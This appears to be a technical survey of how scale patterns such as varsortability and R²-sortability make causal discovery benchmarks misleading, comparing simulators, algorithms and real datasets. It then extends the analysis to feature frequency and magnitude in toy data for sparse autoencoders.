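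The drawback is that weights can be arbitrarily close to zero, so some edges will be too weak for any method to detect with a realistic sample size.

### Sortability under each simulator

Herman and colleagues measured both patterns on random Erdős–Rényi graphs with 20 variables and varying density. They computed the distributions from 5,000 random models with 100 rows of data each.

| Simulator | Varsortability | R²-sortability |
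|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, noise variance 1 | High | High |
| Weights divided by expected scale | Below 0.5 on average | Below 0.5 on average |
| Half causes, half noise | About 0.5 | Far below 0.5 |
| iSCM | About 0.5 | Slightly below 0.5, lower in dense graphs |
| Onion adaptation | Far below 0.5 | Slightly above 0.5 in sparse graphs, below in dense ones |
| Unitless generation | About 0.5 on average | Slightly below 0.5 |

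They argue that a slightly reversed R² pattern is natural. In a collider A → B ← C, the other variables cannot predict B's own noise, so B's R² cannot exceed the share of variance that its causes explain. In a fork A ← B → C, A and C act as separate noisy measurements of B. Each additional effect improves the prediction of B, so B's R² can get arbitrarily close to 1. Causes with many effects can therefore have a higher R² than effects with many causes.

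Other measurements differ from parts of the table. The iSCM paper reports an R²-sortability of about 0.5 for common graphs, but *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* finds high values for iSCMs, especially on scale-free graphs. It also finds a varsortability of about 0.5 for the onion adaptation. The weights in that paper lie between 0.5 and 1 and, as stated, are all positive. Positive weights make parents reinforce one another, which could explain the higher R² of variables late in the causal order. For the onion adaptation, the difference may come from software versions, since Herman and colleagues cite the 2024 preprint and the later paper used a newer release.

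### How the ranking of algorithms changes

The iSCM paper also compared causal discovery methods on raw, standardized and iSCM data. The researchers used the standard weights, Gaussian noise of variance 1, 1,000 rows and 20 models per setting, and scored the arrows with F1. The differences were larger for linear models than for non-linear ones:

- Sorting by variance did best on raw data. R²-SortnRegress did well on raw and standardized data and worse on iSCM data.
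- AVICI, a neural network that learns to predict graphs from simulated datasets, followed the same pattern as R²-SortnRegress. Its training data came from standardized models, so it may have learned to use the R² pattern.
- NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV did best on raw data and worst on standardized data. On iSCM data, NOTEARS recovered part of the loss and GOLEM-EV a little.
- GOLEM-NV and CAM, which searches over causal orders and estimates each variable's noise variance, generally did better on iSCM data than on standardized data.
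- PC and GES, a greedy search over equivalence classes, also did better on iSCM data, particularly on large graphs.

The gains for PC fit the theory. In standardized data, a variable late in the causal order is almost a copy of its parent, so conditioning on one leaves hardly any information in the other, and a test can mistake a real dependence for independence. Standard simulations had therefore helped some methods and hurt others.

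Varsortability and noise ratios are competing explanations for the success of NOTEARS. The researchers built models with 100 variables that kept the high varsortability of raw data, 0.99 on average, but had the noise variances of either standardized models or iSCMs. NOTEARS did worse with the noise from standardized models, so very unequal noise variances hurt it even when the order by variance almost matches the causal order. This supports Ng and colleagues' view that varsortability alone does not explain why NOTEARS performs so much worse after standardization.

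Herman and colleagues found a similar change in ranking. On raw data from the standard recipe, NOTEARS scored far above most methods, and BOSS, a score-based search over causal orders, was close behind. NOTEARS's score fell sharply on every repaired simulator, most of all on the onion adaptation, and BOSS became the best method. BOSS scored notably lower on unitless data than on the other repaired simulators and lost much of its lead there. Simulators with similar sortability can therefore produce different comparisons between methods.

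### The graph itself carries order

All the repairs so far concern weights and noise. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* instead concerns the graph, and defines a variable's relatives as all variables that share an ancestor with it, where every variable counts as its own ancestor. In the earlier example, rainfall affects soil moisture and crop disease, which both affect the harvest. All four variables have rainfall as an ancestor, so each has four relatives, including itself. If fertilizer also affects the harvest, the harvest has five relatives, fertilizer has two (itself and the harvest), and the other three variables still have four.

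The number of relatives never decreases along an arrow, and the proof takes two lines. If x is an ancestor of y, every ancestor of x is also an ancestor of y. The descendants of x's ancestors are therefore among the descendants of y's ancestors:

rel(x) = desc(anc(x)) ⊆ desc(anc(y)) = rel(y)

Along an arrow from x to y, the count rises if y descends from a root that x does not descend from, and otherwise stays the same. Rel-sortability is the share of arrows along which the count rises, with ties counted as one half, so it is never below 0.5. It is 0.5 for the original rainfall graph. With fertilizer it is 0.8, because the count rises along three of the five arrows and ties along the other two. In a chain it is always 0.5, because all variables share one root.

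An analyst can estimate the counts without knowing the graph. Under faithfulness, relatives are dependent and all other pairs are independent, so in linear Gaussian data it is enough to look at correlations:

1. Compute the correlation between every pair of variables.
2. For each variable, count the correlations whose absolute value exceeds a threshold ε.
3. Sort the variables by this count, smallest first.

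The researchers set ε to the smallest correlation that is significant at the 5% level, which is about 0.06 for 1,000 rows. Adding the sparse regression step of sortnregress gives a complete discovery method, rel-SortnRegress. It uses only correlations, so rescaling the data does not change its output.

#### The densities where it works

How often the count rises depends mainly on c, the number of arrows per variable. The useful range of c lies between very sparse and very dense graphs. In very sparse graphs, many variables have only one parent, and a variable with one parent has the same relatives as that parent. In very dense graphs, there are few roots, and most variables descend from all of them.

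For large Erdős–Rényi graphs, the researchers proved a lower bound on the expected score of an arrow from x to y, where q is a variable's relative position in the causal order, from 0 to 1:

½ + ½(1 − exp(e^(−2c·q_y) − e^(−2c·q_x)))

The only new relatives of y that the proof counts are direct parents that are roots and lie between x and y in the order. These roots cannot be relatives of x. For an arrow from position 0.2 to position 0.8, the bound is 0.55 at c = 0.1, 0.69 at c = 1, 0.56 at c = 5 and 0.51 at c = 10. Actual values can be higher because y can also inherit new roots through longer paths.

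In simulations with up to 100 variables, rel-sortability was high for Erdős–Rényi graphs with about one to five arrows per variable, and the upper limit rose slowly with graph size. The range was wider for scale-free graphs. Most benchmarks use graphs in the range where rel-sortability is high. The paper lists graph settings from 26 publications between 1995 and 2025, all with 0.75 to 4 arrows per variable. The list is a selection, but it includes the NOTEARS and GOLEM papers and the iSCM paper itself.

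The researchers then simulated 30-variable graphs with standardized models, iSCMs, the onion adaptation and unitless generation. True rel-sortability does not depend on the simulator, since all four take the graph as given. The estimate from correlations was close to the true value for standardized models and iSCMs. For the onion adaptation and unitless generation, it was too low in sparse graphs and slightly too high in dense ones. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, rel-sortability tended to be highest where R²-sortability was lowest, so a benchmark that looks neutral on one measure may not be neutral on the other.

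Sorting by relatives also worked well for causal discovery. In moderately sparse Erdős–Rényi graphs, rel-SortnRegress matched or beat R²-SortnRegress on data from all three simulators designed to remove the other patterns. With one or two arrows per variable, it came close to the best method in the comparison on raw, standardized and iSCM data.

### Small equivalence classes and the FLOP comparison

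That best method was FLOP, a score-based search over causal orders and parent sets that returns only a Markov equivalence class. It beat all the other methods at recovering the full DAG except in the densest graphs. The researchers suspected that the equivalence classes in these simulations were small, and checked this on 100 random graphs of 30 variables for each density:

| Arrows per variable | Average class size, Erdős–Rényi | Undecided arrows, Erdős–Rényi | Average class size, scale-free | Undecided arrows, scale-free |
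|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 28% | 36 | 16% |
| 2 | 28 | 9% | 65 | 11% |
| 4 | 12 | 3% | 22 | 4% |

At two arrows per variable, a class of 28 DAGs leaves the directions of only five or six of about 60 arrows undecided. A method that finds the class and guesses those directions will get nearly the whole graph right.

Relatives partly explain why the classes are small. The paper proves that if rel-sortability is 1, the class contains only the true DAG. In that case, the number of relatives rises along every arrow. If every two parents of a variable y were linked, the last parent in the causal order would descend from all the others. It would then have the same ancestors as y, apart from y itself, and so the same relatives. Every variable with parents must therefore have two parents with no link between them. These form a collider, which independence tests can detect. Any remaining parent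 of y causes one of the parents in such a collider, so its arrow must also point into y to avoid a loop.

In the rainfall graph with fertilizer, the two tied arrows, from rainfall to moisture and to disease, are also the two whose directions independence tests cannot determine. This match does not hold for every graph. In A → B ← C with an additional arrow B → D, B and D have the same count, yet the Markov equivalence class contains only one DAG. How class size relates to rel-sortability below 1 remains an open question.

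Kugler and colleagues tested how much of FLOP's success comes from the graphs. They compared it with DirectLiNGAM on data with non-Gaussian noise, which DirectLiNGAM requires. Each setting used 50 graphs, with 50 variables, 1,000 rows and weights between 0.25 and 1 in absolute value. FLOP returns a class of DAGs, so they drew one at random from that class. On Erdős–Rényi graphs with an average of four parents per variable, FLOP had a lower SHD than DirectLiNGAM, although only DirectLiNGAM has a guarantee of finding the full DAG.

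DirectLiNGAM did better than FLOP on chains without colliders, reversing the result on random graphs. Each chain has 50 DAGs in its Markov equivalence class, and FLOP found all the links but chose their directions arbitrarily. Its SHD was therefore at most 49, the number of arrows in the chain. The noise, weights and sample size were the same as before, so FLOP's earlier lead depended on the type of graph.

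FLOP also got worse on denser graphs, while DirectLiNGAM remained fairly stable. At an average of 16 parents per variable, more search effort often led FLOP to wrong graphs that scored at least as well as the true graph, so a better search would not fix the problem. DirectLiNGAM failed when the noise was close to Gaussian. On graphs with an average of eight parents per variable and uniform noise, FLOP did better on SHD, but DirectLiNGAM did better on a score that counts wrong predictions about interventions.

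### Time-series graphs as an alternative

Choosing very dense or very sparse graphs would lower rel-sortability, but it changes the difficulty of the problem in other ways. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* proposes building DAGs from time series instead. The designer first draws a summary graph in which every variable affects itself and loops are allowed. The simulator then copies each variable for every time step. An arrow i → j in the summary graph becomes an arrow from i at each time step to j at the next, so the resulting graph has no loops.

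If every variable in a connected summary graph can reach every other one along the arrows, each variable eventually influences all the others, so after enough time steps all later copies of the variables descend from the same roots and have the same relatives. The researchers proved that rel-sortability then approaches 0.5 as the number of time steps grows. A simple way to meet the condition is to draw an undirected random graph and replace every link with two arrows in opposite directions.

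The convergence is slow. For 100 random summary graphs with ten variables, rel-sortability averaged 0.88 with five time steps, 0.67 with ten and 0.53 with fifty. With fifty steps, the full graph has 500 nodes, far more than most discovery benchmarks. The proposal also doesn't specify the weights or noise, so variance or R² could still follow the time order. Herman and colleagues found a slight tendency of this kind in their own time-series simulator, where R²-sortability averaged above 0.5, although they had designed it to give every variable a variance of 1.

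## Whether real data are sortable

Every sortability score compares some ordering of the variables with the causal order, so computing one requires the true graph. The designer of a simulation has that graph, but someone analysing real data is usually trying to find it. The evidence on real data therefore comes from the few systems whose causal structure researchers think they know: the immune-cell proteins, some rivers, a set of laboratory devices, and a collection of expert-drawn graphs.

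### The immune-cell data

In 2021, Reisach and colleagues resampled the immune-cell data and found an average varsortability of 0.57 (standard deviation 0.01), so variance rises along the accepted causal paths only slightly more often than expected by chance. In 2023 they reported an average varsortability of 0.65, again over resamples. They also found an R²-sortability of 0.82 on the full dataset and an average of 0.79 over 30 resamples.

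Resampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.57 and 0.65, since the 2021 figure barely changed between resamples. A difference in the data or the reference graph is more plausible, because several versions of both are in use. The 2023 paper used only the 853 measurements taken without interventions and a network of 17 arrows, while Zheng and colleagues had used 7,466 measurements and 20 arrows. In such a small graph, swapping two variables in the order by variance can also change the score by several hundredths.

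The 2023 paper ran five methods on the 30 resampled datasets. The table gives their average errors, where lower is better:

| Method | SID | SHD |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 43.7 | 11.4 |
| Sorting by variance, then regression | 45.1 | 15.5 |
| Sorting by R², then regression | 48.1 | 14.4 |
| FGES | 48.4 | 12.8 |
| Random order, then regression | 52.6 | 16.2 |
| Empty graph | 53 | 17 |

None of the methods did well. PC was the best on both measures, but its SID across resamples (37 to 49) overlapped with that of a random order (42 to 59). Sorting by variance had a lower SID than sorting by R², although R² matched the causal order much better. For a single small network, a sortability score is a poor guide to how well the matching baseline will do. An R²-sortability of 0.82 is also below the level at which sorting by R² beat the established methods in simulations.

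The 2021 paper compared methods on raw and standardized versions of the immune-cell data, and no algorithm dominated on either. NOTEARS and GOLEM-EV performed much worse on simulated data after standardization, but they did not show this drop consistently on the immune-cell data. This would be expected if their advantage in simulations came from a scale pattern that these data mostly lack.

### Rivers

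Lohse and Wahl (2024), in *Sortability of Time Series Data*, looked for real time series with a known graph. They used summary graphs, in which an arrow means that one series affects another at some delay. They left out pairs of series that influence each other, because such pairs have no causal order, and counted every other connected pair once.

Their first source was a set of extreme flow measurements from stations on the Danube and on three sections of the Colorado. The task is to recover the river network without knowing where the stations are. The direction of flow serves as the true graph, although it is not quite a causal graph because high water downstream can hold back water upstream. The table gives the two sortabilities and the F1 scores of four methods. PCMCI⁺ is a version of PCMCI that can also orient arrows within a time step.

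| River | Varsortability | R²-sortability | PCMCI⁺ | Sorting by decreasing variance | Sorting by increasing R² | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Lower Colorado | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Middle Colorado | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Upper Colorado | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Variance tends to fall along the causal order on all four rivers, and on the Danube it almost always does. Lohse and Wahl hypothesize that this happens because a river gets wider and its catchment larger towards the mouth, so an extreme flow changes the water's speed less there. They also hypothesize that the pattern is weaker on the Colorado because the data cover only parts of the river.

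An analyst who knew that variance falls along the causal order could sort by decreasing variance, but this helped much less than the sortabilities suggest. It clearly beat a random order only on the Danube, and its F1 there was still far below that of PCMCI⁺. On the upper Colorado, sorting by decreasing variance scored 0.11 and sorting by increasing variance scored 0.26, although varsortability there is below 0.5, which would favor decreasing variance. Sorting by R² matched PCMCI⁺ on one of the four rivers.

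### Laboratory devices

The second source was the Causal Chambers, computer-controlled devices in which sensors respond to settings such as light or air flow. Their builders know which parts affect which. In 17 datasets from the chambers, Lohse and Wahl found varsortabilities between 0.78 and 1.00, with all but one at 0.90 or higher, and R²-sortabilities between 0.01 and 0.46. Their abstract describes the real datasets as highly varsortable, which is true of the chamber data but not of the river data.

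They conjecture that the settings a user controls come first in the causal order, and that turbulence and other disturbances add more and more noise further down. The variance would then rise while the share that the causes explain falls. High varsortability could also partly reflect the experimenter's choices. The experimenter decides how much the settings vary, and a setting that stays constant during an experiment has zero variance, so any noisy sensor varies more than it does. The 17 datasets also come from the same few devices, so they provide much less evidence than 17 independent systems would.

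Lohse and Wahl ran discovery methods on two of these datasets, with varsortabilities of 0.99 and 0.98. Sorting by variance got F1 scores of 0.37 and 0.24, compared with 0.25 and 0.19 for a random order and 0.08 and 0.20 for PCMCI⁺. On the second dataset, sorting by increasing R² scored 0.25, even though R² falls along nearly every causal path. Most of the error therefore seems to come from choosing which arrows to include once the order is fixed.

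#### A disputed definition of R² for time series

The R²-sortabilities of the rivers and devices are not comparable with the 0.82 for the immune cells. For each series, Lohse and Wahl computed the share of variance that the present and past values of the other series explain, excluding the series' own past. Herman and colleagues object that a series with a large variance may depend mostly on its own past, which would give it a low R² under this definition. Strong varsortability would then accompany a reversed R² pattern, as it does in the devices.

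They propose including the past of the whole system in the definition. In their simulated example with five series, this change moves R²-sortability from above 0.5 to below 0.5. They did not recompute the values for the rivers or the devices, so it is unknown whether the R² patterns there would hold under the new definition.

### Climate and weather series

The data from the Causality 4 Climate competition are simulated or partly simulated, so they are not a third real source. Herman and colleagues describe how the more realistic series were made. The organizers extracted the main patterns of variation from the output of large climate simulations, fitted a linear time-series model to those patterns, and used the model's residuals to set the size of the noise. They then generated the series from the fitted model.

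Lohse and Wahl found average varsortabilities of 0.90 to 0.91 for the climate-based series and 0.77 to 0.84 for the weather-based ones. The purely artificial linear series scored 0.59 to 0.66, and a non-linear logistic model scored 0.21. R²-sortability was 0.19 to 0.30 for the climate-based series and about 0.5 for the weather-based ones.

These figures are informative about real scales, because the fit preserved the relative size of the climate patterns. They are less informative about causes, because the "true" graph consists of the links in a regression model, and a regression coefficient in a climate simulation need not correspond to a physical influence. Herman and colleagues make the same criticism of generators that rely on a non-causal fit.

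### The shape of real graphs

Rel-sortability depends only on the graph, so you can compute it without measurements. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* computed it for 11 published graphs. Five are from the bnlearn repository, a collection of networks used as test cases, and six are from causalAssembly, which models a manufacturing line with five production stations.

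| Graph | Variables | Arrows | Rel-sortability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Immune cells | 11 | 17 | 0.50 |
| Assembly station 3 | 16 | 11 | 0.68 |
| Asia | 8 | 8 | 0.69 |
| Assembly station 1 | 6 | 7 | 0.71 |
| Assembly station 4 | 26 | 47 | 0.73 |
| Assembly station 5 | 16 | 16 | 0.81 |
| Alarm | 37 | 46 | 0.86 |
| Assembly station 2 | 34 | 77 | 0.90 |
| Full assembly line | 98 | 485 | 0.96 |
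| Andes | 223 | 338 | 0.96 |

A score of 0.50 means that the two variables joined by each arrow have the same number of relatives. Each connected part of the immune-cell network must therefore have a single root, because two roots would not be relatives of each other and the count would have to rise somewhere below them. Sorting by number of relatives doesn't help on this network, although R² matches the causal order fairly well. The two scores are not on quite the same scale, because rel-sortability counts arrows while the other two scores count paths.

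The paper concludes that real graphs vary widely and that the usual random graphs may not represent them. The table supports the first claim better than the second, because all four graphs with more than 30 variables score 0.86 or higher, about as high as the random graphs in common benchmarks. A simulator tuned to a rel-sortability of 0.5 would resemble the immune-cell network but differ greatly from the assembly-line graph.

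These scores are uncertain evidence about nature, because some of the graphs are textbook examples and the score depends on which variables the modeller included. If the assembly-line graph had one more variable that affected every root, such as the factory's temperature, every other variable would descend from it and all variables would have the same relatives. The score would then drop from 0.96 to 0.50. A high rel-sortability therefore partly reflects how many common causes the modeller left out.

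### Artifact or assumption

Reisach and colleagues treat sortability as an unstated assumption in simulations about how the data arose. They doubt that steadily rising variance is common in nature, because variables late in the causal order would take implausible values, and they call the R²-sortability of real data an open question. Varsortability ranges from 0.07 to 1.00 in a few systems, which supports their caution. Lohse and Wahl's simulated time series averaged between 0.54 and 0.58, so a benchmark that copied them would contain few cases as extreme as the Danube or the devices. The advice to measure and report sortability applies only to benchmarks, because someone with a new dataset can state the assumption but cannot check it.

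Herman and colleagues go further and call varsortability nonphysical. Their main reason, drawn from the chain X → Y → Z, is that a variable's variance should not depend on how many of its ancestors the researcher measured. This is a good argument against simulators that give every root the same small variance. It is weaker against varsortability itself, because the model Y → Z that remains without X is still perfectly varsortable.

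The argument is stronger when applied backward along the causal order. Herman and colleagues point out that a modeller can always add earlier causes, because no variable in practice is a first cause. If variance grew at every step of an endless history, everything measured today would have an enormous variance. Variance can therefore grow along the causal order only for a stretch, such as the path from a device's settings to its sensors. This rules out a general law, but individual systems can still show a strong pattern. That makes it less surprising that Jonas Wahl co-authored both this paper, which is about what to expect on average, and the 2024 study, which is about particular systems and warns against dismissing scales as arbitrary.

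Herman and colleagues also expect R² to fall slightly along the causal order in real systems. The immune-cell network's R²-sortability of 0.82 contradicts that prediction, but it is weak counterevidence because individual networks from their simulator vary widely around the average. The river and device data cannot settle the question while the definition of R² for time series is in dispute.

Kugler and colleagues argue for using sortability as an identifiability assumption, citing Lohse and Wahl as evidence that it may be a property of some real data. The citation supports only the narrower claim that scale can be informative if the analyst already knows whether variance rises or falls along the causal order. Scale was informative both on the Danube and in the devices, but in opposite directions, and an analyst who assumed that variance rises would get the Danube's order almost exactly backwards.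 Lohse and Wahl accept that the direction must be known, and add that physical knowledge good enough to supply it might make causal discovery unnecessary.

Kugler and colleagues make a stronger argument when they compare sortability with faithfulness, an accepted assumption that is less safe than its reputation. Exact cancellations may be improbable, but methods that rely on faithfulness can guarantee reliable results at a known sample size only if every dependence that the graph implies exceeds a fixed threshold. They cite 2013 work by Caroline Uhler and others, who showed that violations of this stronger version of faithfulness are not rare and become more common as graphs get larger and denser.

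Still, unlike faithfulness, varsortability depends on the units of measurement. R²-sortability is unit-free, so it is a better candidate for an assumption than varsortability, but the only evidence for it outside time series comes from a single network of 11 proteins.

Another example from Kugler and colleagues compares better with faithfulness. In a study that follows people over time, the analyst often knows when each variable was measured, and a cause cannot come after its effect. This knowledge gives the analyst an order of the variables, which sorting by variance is meant to provide, but it comes from the study's records instead of the data values. Kugler and colleagues even call the usual problem, in which the analyst has no such information, contrived.

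They concede that neither theory nor benchmark design alone can decide whether sortability is a legitimate assumption, and they look to physically grounded benchmarks such as the Causal Chambers to test whether it is plausible. Such tests are biased toward systems whose causal graph is already known, such as a device that researchers built or a river, whose graph follows from water running downhill. Nobody can compute the score for the systems where people most need causal discovery, such as diseases or economies, because their graphs are unknown. If experiments or timing have established some of the cause-effect pairs, an analyst can check whether variance or R² rises from cause to effect in those pairs. Extending the result to the remaining pairs requires assuming that they behave the same way.

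## Firing frequency and magnitude in toy superposition data

Varsortability misled researchers because three conditions held at once:

1. Tracking: a statistic of the simulated data tracks the right answer, as variance did in the simulations that Reisach and colleagues ran.
2. Use: a method's objective, or a trivial rule, uses that statistic. Squared error usually favors the order by variance, and sortnregress sorts by it directly.
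3. Mismatch: real data lack the pattern, as the immune-cell data mostly do, or have it in another form, as the Danube does.

A pattern in simulated data does no harm if no method uses it, or if real data share it, since a method that uses it is then using real information. A simulator's designer can check whether the pattern tracks the ground truth by computing the statistic, and whether methods could use it by running a baseline. Checking whether real data share the pattern is harder in interpretability, because nobody knows the true features of a language model.

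The most obvious candidate in toy superposition data is scale, because sparse autoencoders (SAEs) minimize squared error, as NOTEARS does.

### How much variance a feature contributes

In the generator x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ, feature i fires with probability pᵢ and has magnitude cᵢ when it fires. If features fire independently, the total variance of the activations is a sum with one term per feature:

pᵢE[cᵢ²] − pᵢ²E[cᵢ]²

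A feature that rarely fires contributes roughly its firing frequency times its mean squared magnitude to the variance of the data, because its squared mean is small. A feature that fires in 5% of samples with magnitude 1 contributes about 0.05. A feature that fires in 0.1% of samples would need a magnitude of about 7 to contribute as much.

A latent that reproduces a feature exactly removes that feature's contribution from the squared error. If an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, and the features do not interfere, it minimizes the error by representing the features with the largest contributions. Multiplying one feature's magnitude by 10 multiplies its contribution by 100, although the feature still stands for the same concept.

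Frequency matters less when latents are plentiful. Suppose a feature of magnitude c fires alone with probability p, and the SAE has the penalty λ‖z‖₁. If c is above λ/2, the best activation for the feature's latent is c − λ/2, which lowers the loss by (c − λ/2)² whenever the feature fires, or p(c − λ/2)² on average. This reduction is positive for any p above zero, so using a spare latent for a rare feature still lowers the loss. In this idealized case, frequency affects which features an SAE represents only if latents or training time are limited.

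Unequal contributions can also help an SAE find the right directions. Take two features at right angles that never fire together, both with magnitude 1, and an SAE with a single latent. If the latent's direction lies between them, at an angle θ from the first feature, it removes

p₁cos²θ + p₂sin²θ

from the squared error. If p₁ is larger than p₂, the best angle is zero, and the latent matches the more frequent feature exactly. If the frequencies are equal, every angle removes the same amount, so a blend of the two features reconstructs the data as well as a pure one. The same thing happened with two causal variables, where squared error chose a direction only if their variances differed. A sparsity penalty breaks the tie in the SAE's case, because the blend fires twice as often.

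Scale still reveals less here than in causal data, where each variable is a column in a table. An analyst cannot sort features by variance or standardize them without first finding their directions. Rescaling the activation coordinates leaves the features' relative contributions almost unchanged if their directions are random. Without the directions, only the simulator's designer can equalize those contributions.

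### Which features an SAE learns first

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that undersized dictionaries approximately recover the most prevalent features, and that larger dictionaries recover these plus the next most prevalent. They assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed feature directions and that every feature sometimes fires without any given other one. The result also requires a suitable sparsity level and a dictionary whose squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size.

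The theorem is about near-optimal dictionaries, which training may not find. Korznikov and colleagues tested trained SAEs on data with very unequal feature frequencies, chosen to reflect the long tails seen in practice. They drew each feature's frequency log-uniformly from 10⁻⁵·⁵ to 10⁻¹·², so the most common features fire about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 316,000. All 3,200 features have the same magnitude distribution, so a feature's contribution to the variance depends only on its frequency.

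The table gives the resulting shares, calculated from the generator's settings rather than taken from the paper. The calculation omits the small second part of the variance formula.

| Most frequent features | Number of features | Rarest of them fires once in | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32 | 17 samples | 9% |
| 7% | 224 | 32 samples | 50% |
| 9% | 288 | 39 samples | 59% |
| 10% | 320 | 43 samples | 63% |
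| 43% | 1,376 | 1,100 samples | 99% |
| 50% | 1,600 | 2,200 samples | 99% |

An SAE that reconstructed the most frequent 10% of features perfectly and ignored the others would therefore have an explained variance of 0.63. The rarer half of the features accounts for less than 1% of the variance, so missing all of them would have almost no effect on that score.

Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per sample, matching the data. All four reached an explained variance of 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered only 7–9%:

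- BatchTopK, which applies TopK's limit on active latents to a whole batch of samples instead of each one
- JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each latent
- Matryoshka, which trains nested subsets of the latents to rebuild the data on their own

Almost all of the recovered features were among the most frequent. Matryoshka SAEs found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones.

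If the three weaker types had recovered only the most frequent 7–9% of features, their explained variance would have been between 0.50 and 0.59. The rest of the 0.71 must come from latents that do not closely match any single feature. In contrast, the features TopK recovered carry up to 99% of the variance, but TopK reconstructed no more of the data than the other types did. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, an SAE can recover a feature's direction without accurately detecting when the feature is active.

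Korznikov and colleagues attribute the poor recovery to the reconstruction objective, which biases SAEs toward frequent features. Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because the three weaker SAE types recovered almost no features when all features were equally frequent. They recovered a few hundred when frequencies were unequal. This fits the two-feature calculation, but the explanation may also be simpler: the most common features in the unequal data fire ten times as often as any feature in the equal data, so the SAEs train on many more examples of them.

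Limited width cannot explain the missing rare features either, since each SAE had as many latents as there were features. Interference is a more likely cause. About 20 other features are active in a typical sample, and their random overlaps with any one direction add up to noise with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, while a typical feature has magnitude 1. The noise alone exceeds that magnitude in about 2% of samples. The median feature fires in only 0.04% of samples, so a latent aligned with it would have poor training data, with dozens of false alarms for every real firing.

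The conditions for a misleading benchmark are therefore only partly met. Squared error depends on scale, and scale tracks which features an SAE will find. But the heavy-tailed data lowered the recovery score for TopK and left it low for the others, so the benchmark did not make them look better. Explained variance is misleadingly good because it weights each feature by its contribution to the variance. Recovery scores can also be misleadingly high if they leave out the features that an SAE missed. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with a quarter as many latents as features for SynthSAEBench, and average the matches over the latents.

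### Equal frequencies and magnitudes

The simplest toy data, such as those of Elhage and colleagues, have the opposite problem, because all features are equally frequent and equally strong on average. Theoretical work often makes the same simplification. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) analyzes when an SAE can fully recover the true features, and assumes that all features are drawn independently from the same distribution, with the same sparsity level.

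When features contribute equally, none is rare and none dominates the error. This resembles standardization in causal discovery, but it also removes a difficulty that users face. Recovering every feature on such data does not show that a method can learn a feature that fires 1,000 times less often than another. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features at equal frequencies, more than twice the share it recovered on the heavy-tailed data.

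The ranking of methods also seems specific to the simulation. Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's lead an artifact of the simplified setup, because it did not carry over when they compared trained SAEs with partly random ones on a real language model.

### A method that relies on the order of frequencies

Ordered SAEs use differences in scale by design. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) trains an SAE so that the first latent alone, the first two, the first three and so on each reconstruct the data as well as possible. The first latent should then represent the feature that reduces reconstruction error most.

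The test used toy data with 100 features in 80 dimensions and five active features per sample. The probability of drawing the feature of rank j was proportional to j⁻¹·², and all features had the same magnitude distribution. The table gives averages over ten training runs. Recovery is the average cosine similarity between each true direction and its matched latent. Order agreement is the rank correlation between the order of the latents and the true order by frequency.

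| SAE type | Recovery | Order agreement | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Ordered | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

The low squared error surprised Wang and colleagues because the ordering restricts the solutions available to the SAE. They ran a second test on a different synthetic design to reduce the influence of their training settings. In that test, ordered SAEs agreed with the true order better than the other types did, but their squared error was higher and their consistency was similar. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, ordered SAEs were less consistent between training runs than Matryoshka SAEs overall, although their first latents were more consistent.

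This is the closest parallel to NOTEARS among these experiments, since a method that uses differences in scale had a large lead on one simulator and lost it elsewhere. The evidence is weak, however. Wang and colleagues also froze latents one at a time during training in the first toy test, but not on Gemma 2 2B. Consistency between runs is also not the same as recovery of true features. They did not repeat the first test with equal frequencies, which would have shown how much of the lead depended on the frequency order.

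Their theory also relies on the simulator's choice of magnitudes. One theorem states that the ordered objective recovers the true features in order of frequency if the dictionary meets a standard uniqueness condition. The proof does not rule out other orders, and the statement fails in a small example. Suppose two features at right angles never fire together. One fires in 50% of samples with magnitude 1, and the other in 40% with magnitude 2. Their contributions to the squared error are 0.5 and 1.6, so the objective puts the less frequent feature first. The theorem's order is correct if frequency and contribution rank the features the same way, as they do in the toy data.

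### Frequencies and magnitudes in language models

Whether these patterns are artifacts depends on how real features behave, but the available measurements are of SAE latents. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) trained three TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 to 65,000 latents, and ranked the latents by how often they fired. In the middle of the ranking, frequency fell roughly as a power of rank, with exponents between −1.0 and −1.2. The rarest latents fired even less often than this power law predicts. Mean squared activation, which corresponds to a feature's contribution to the variance, followed a similar pattern, with exponents between −1.03 and −1.27.

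Heavy-tailed frequencies are therefore not just a convention of the simulators, and the mismatch condition fails for them in broad terms. Other evidence points the same way:

- Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed in advance how many tokens each latent could fire on. A heavy-tailed allocation preserved over 10% more of the language model's performance than an equal one.
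- Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in SAEs with some 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE, as their theory predicts if larger dictionaries keep the most prevalent features.
- *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialized SAEs for rare concepts because ordinary ones represent them poorly.

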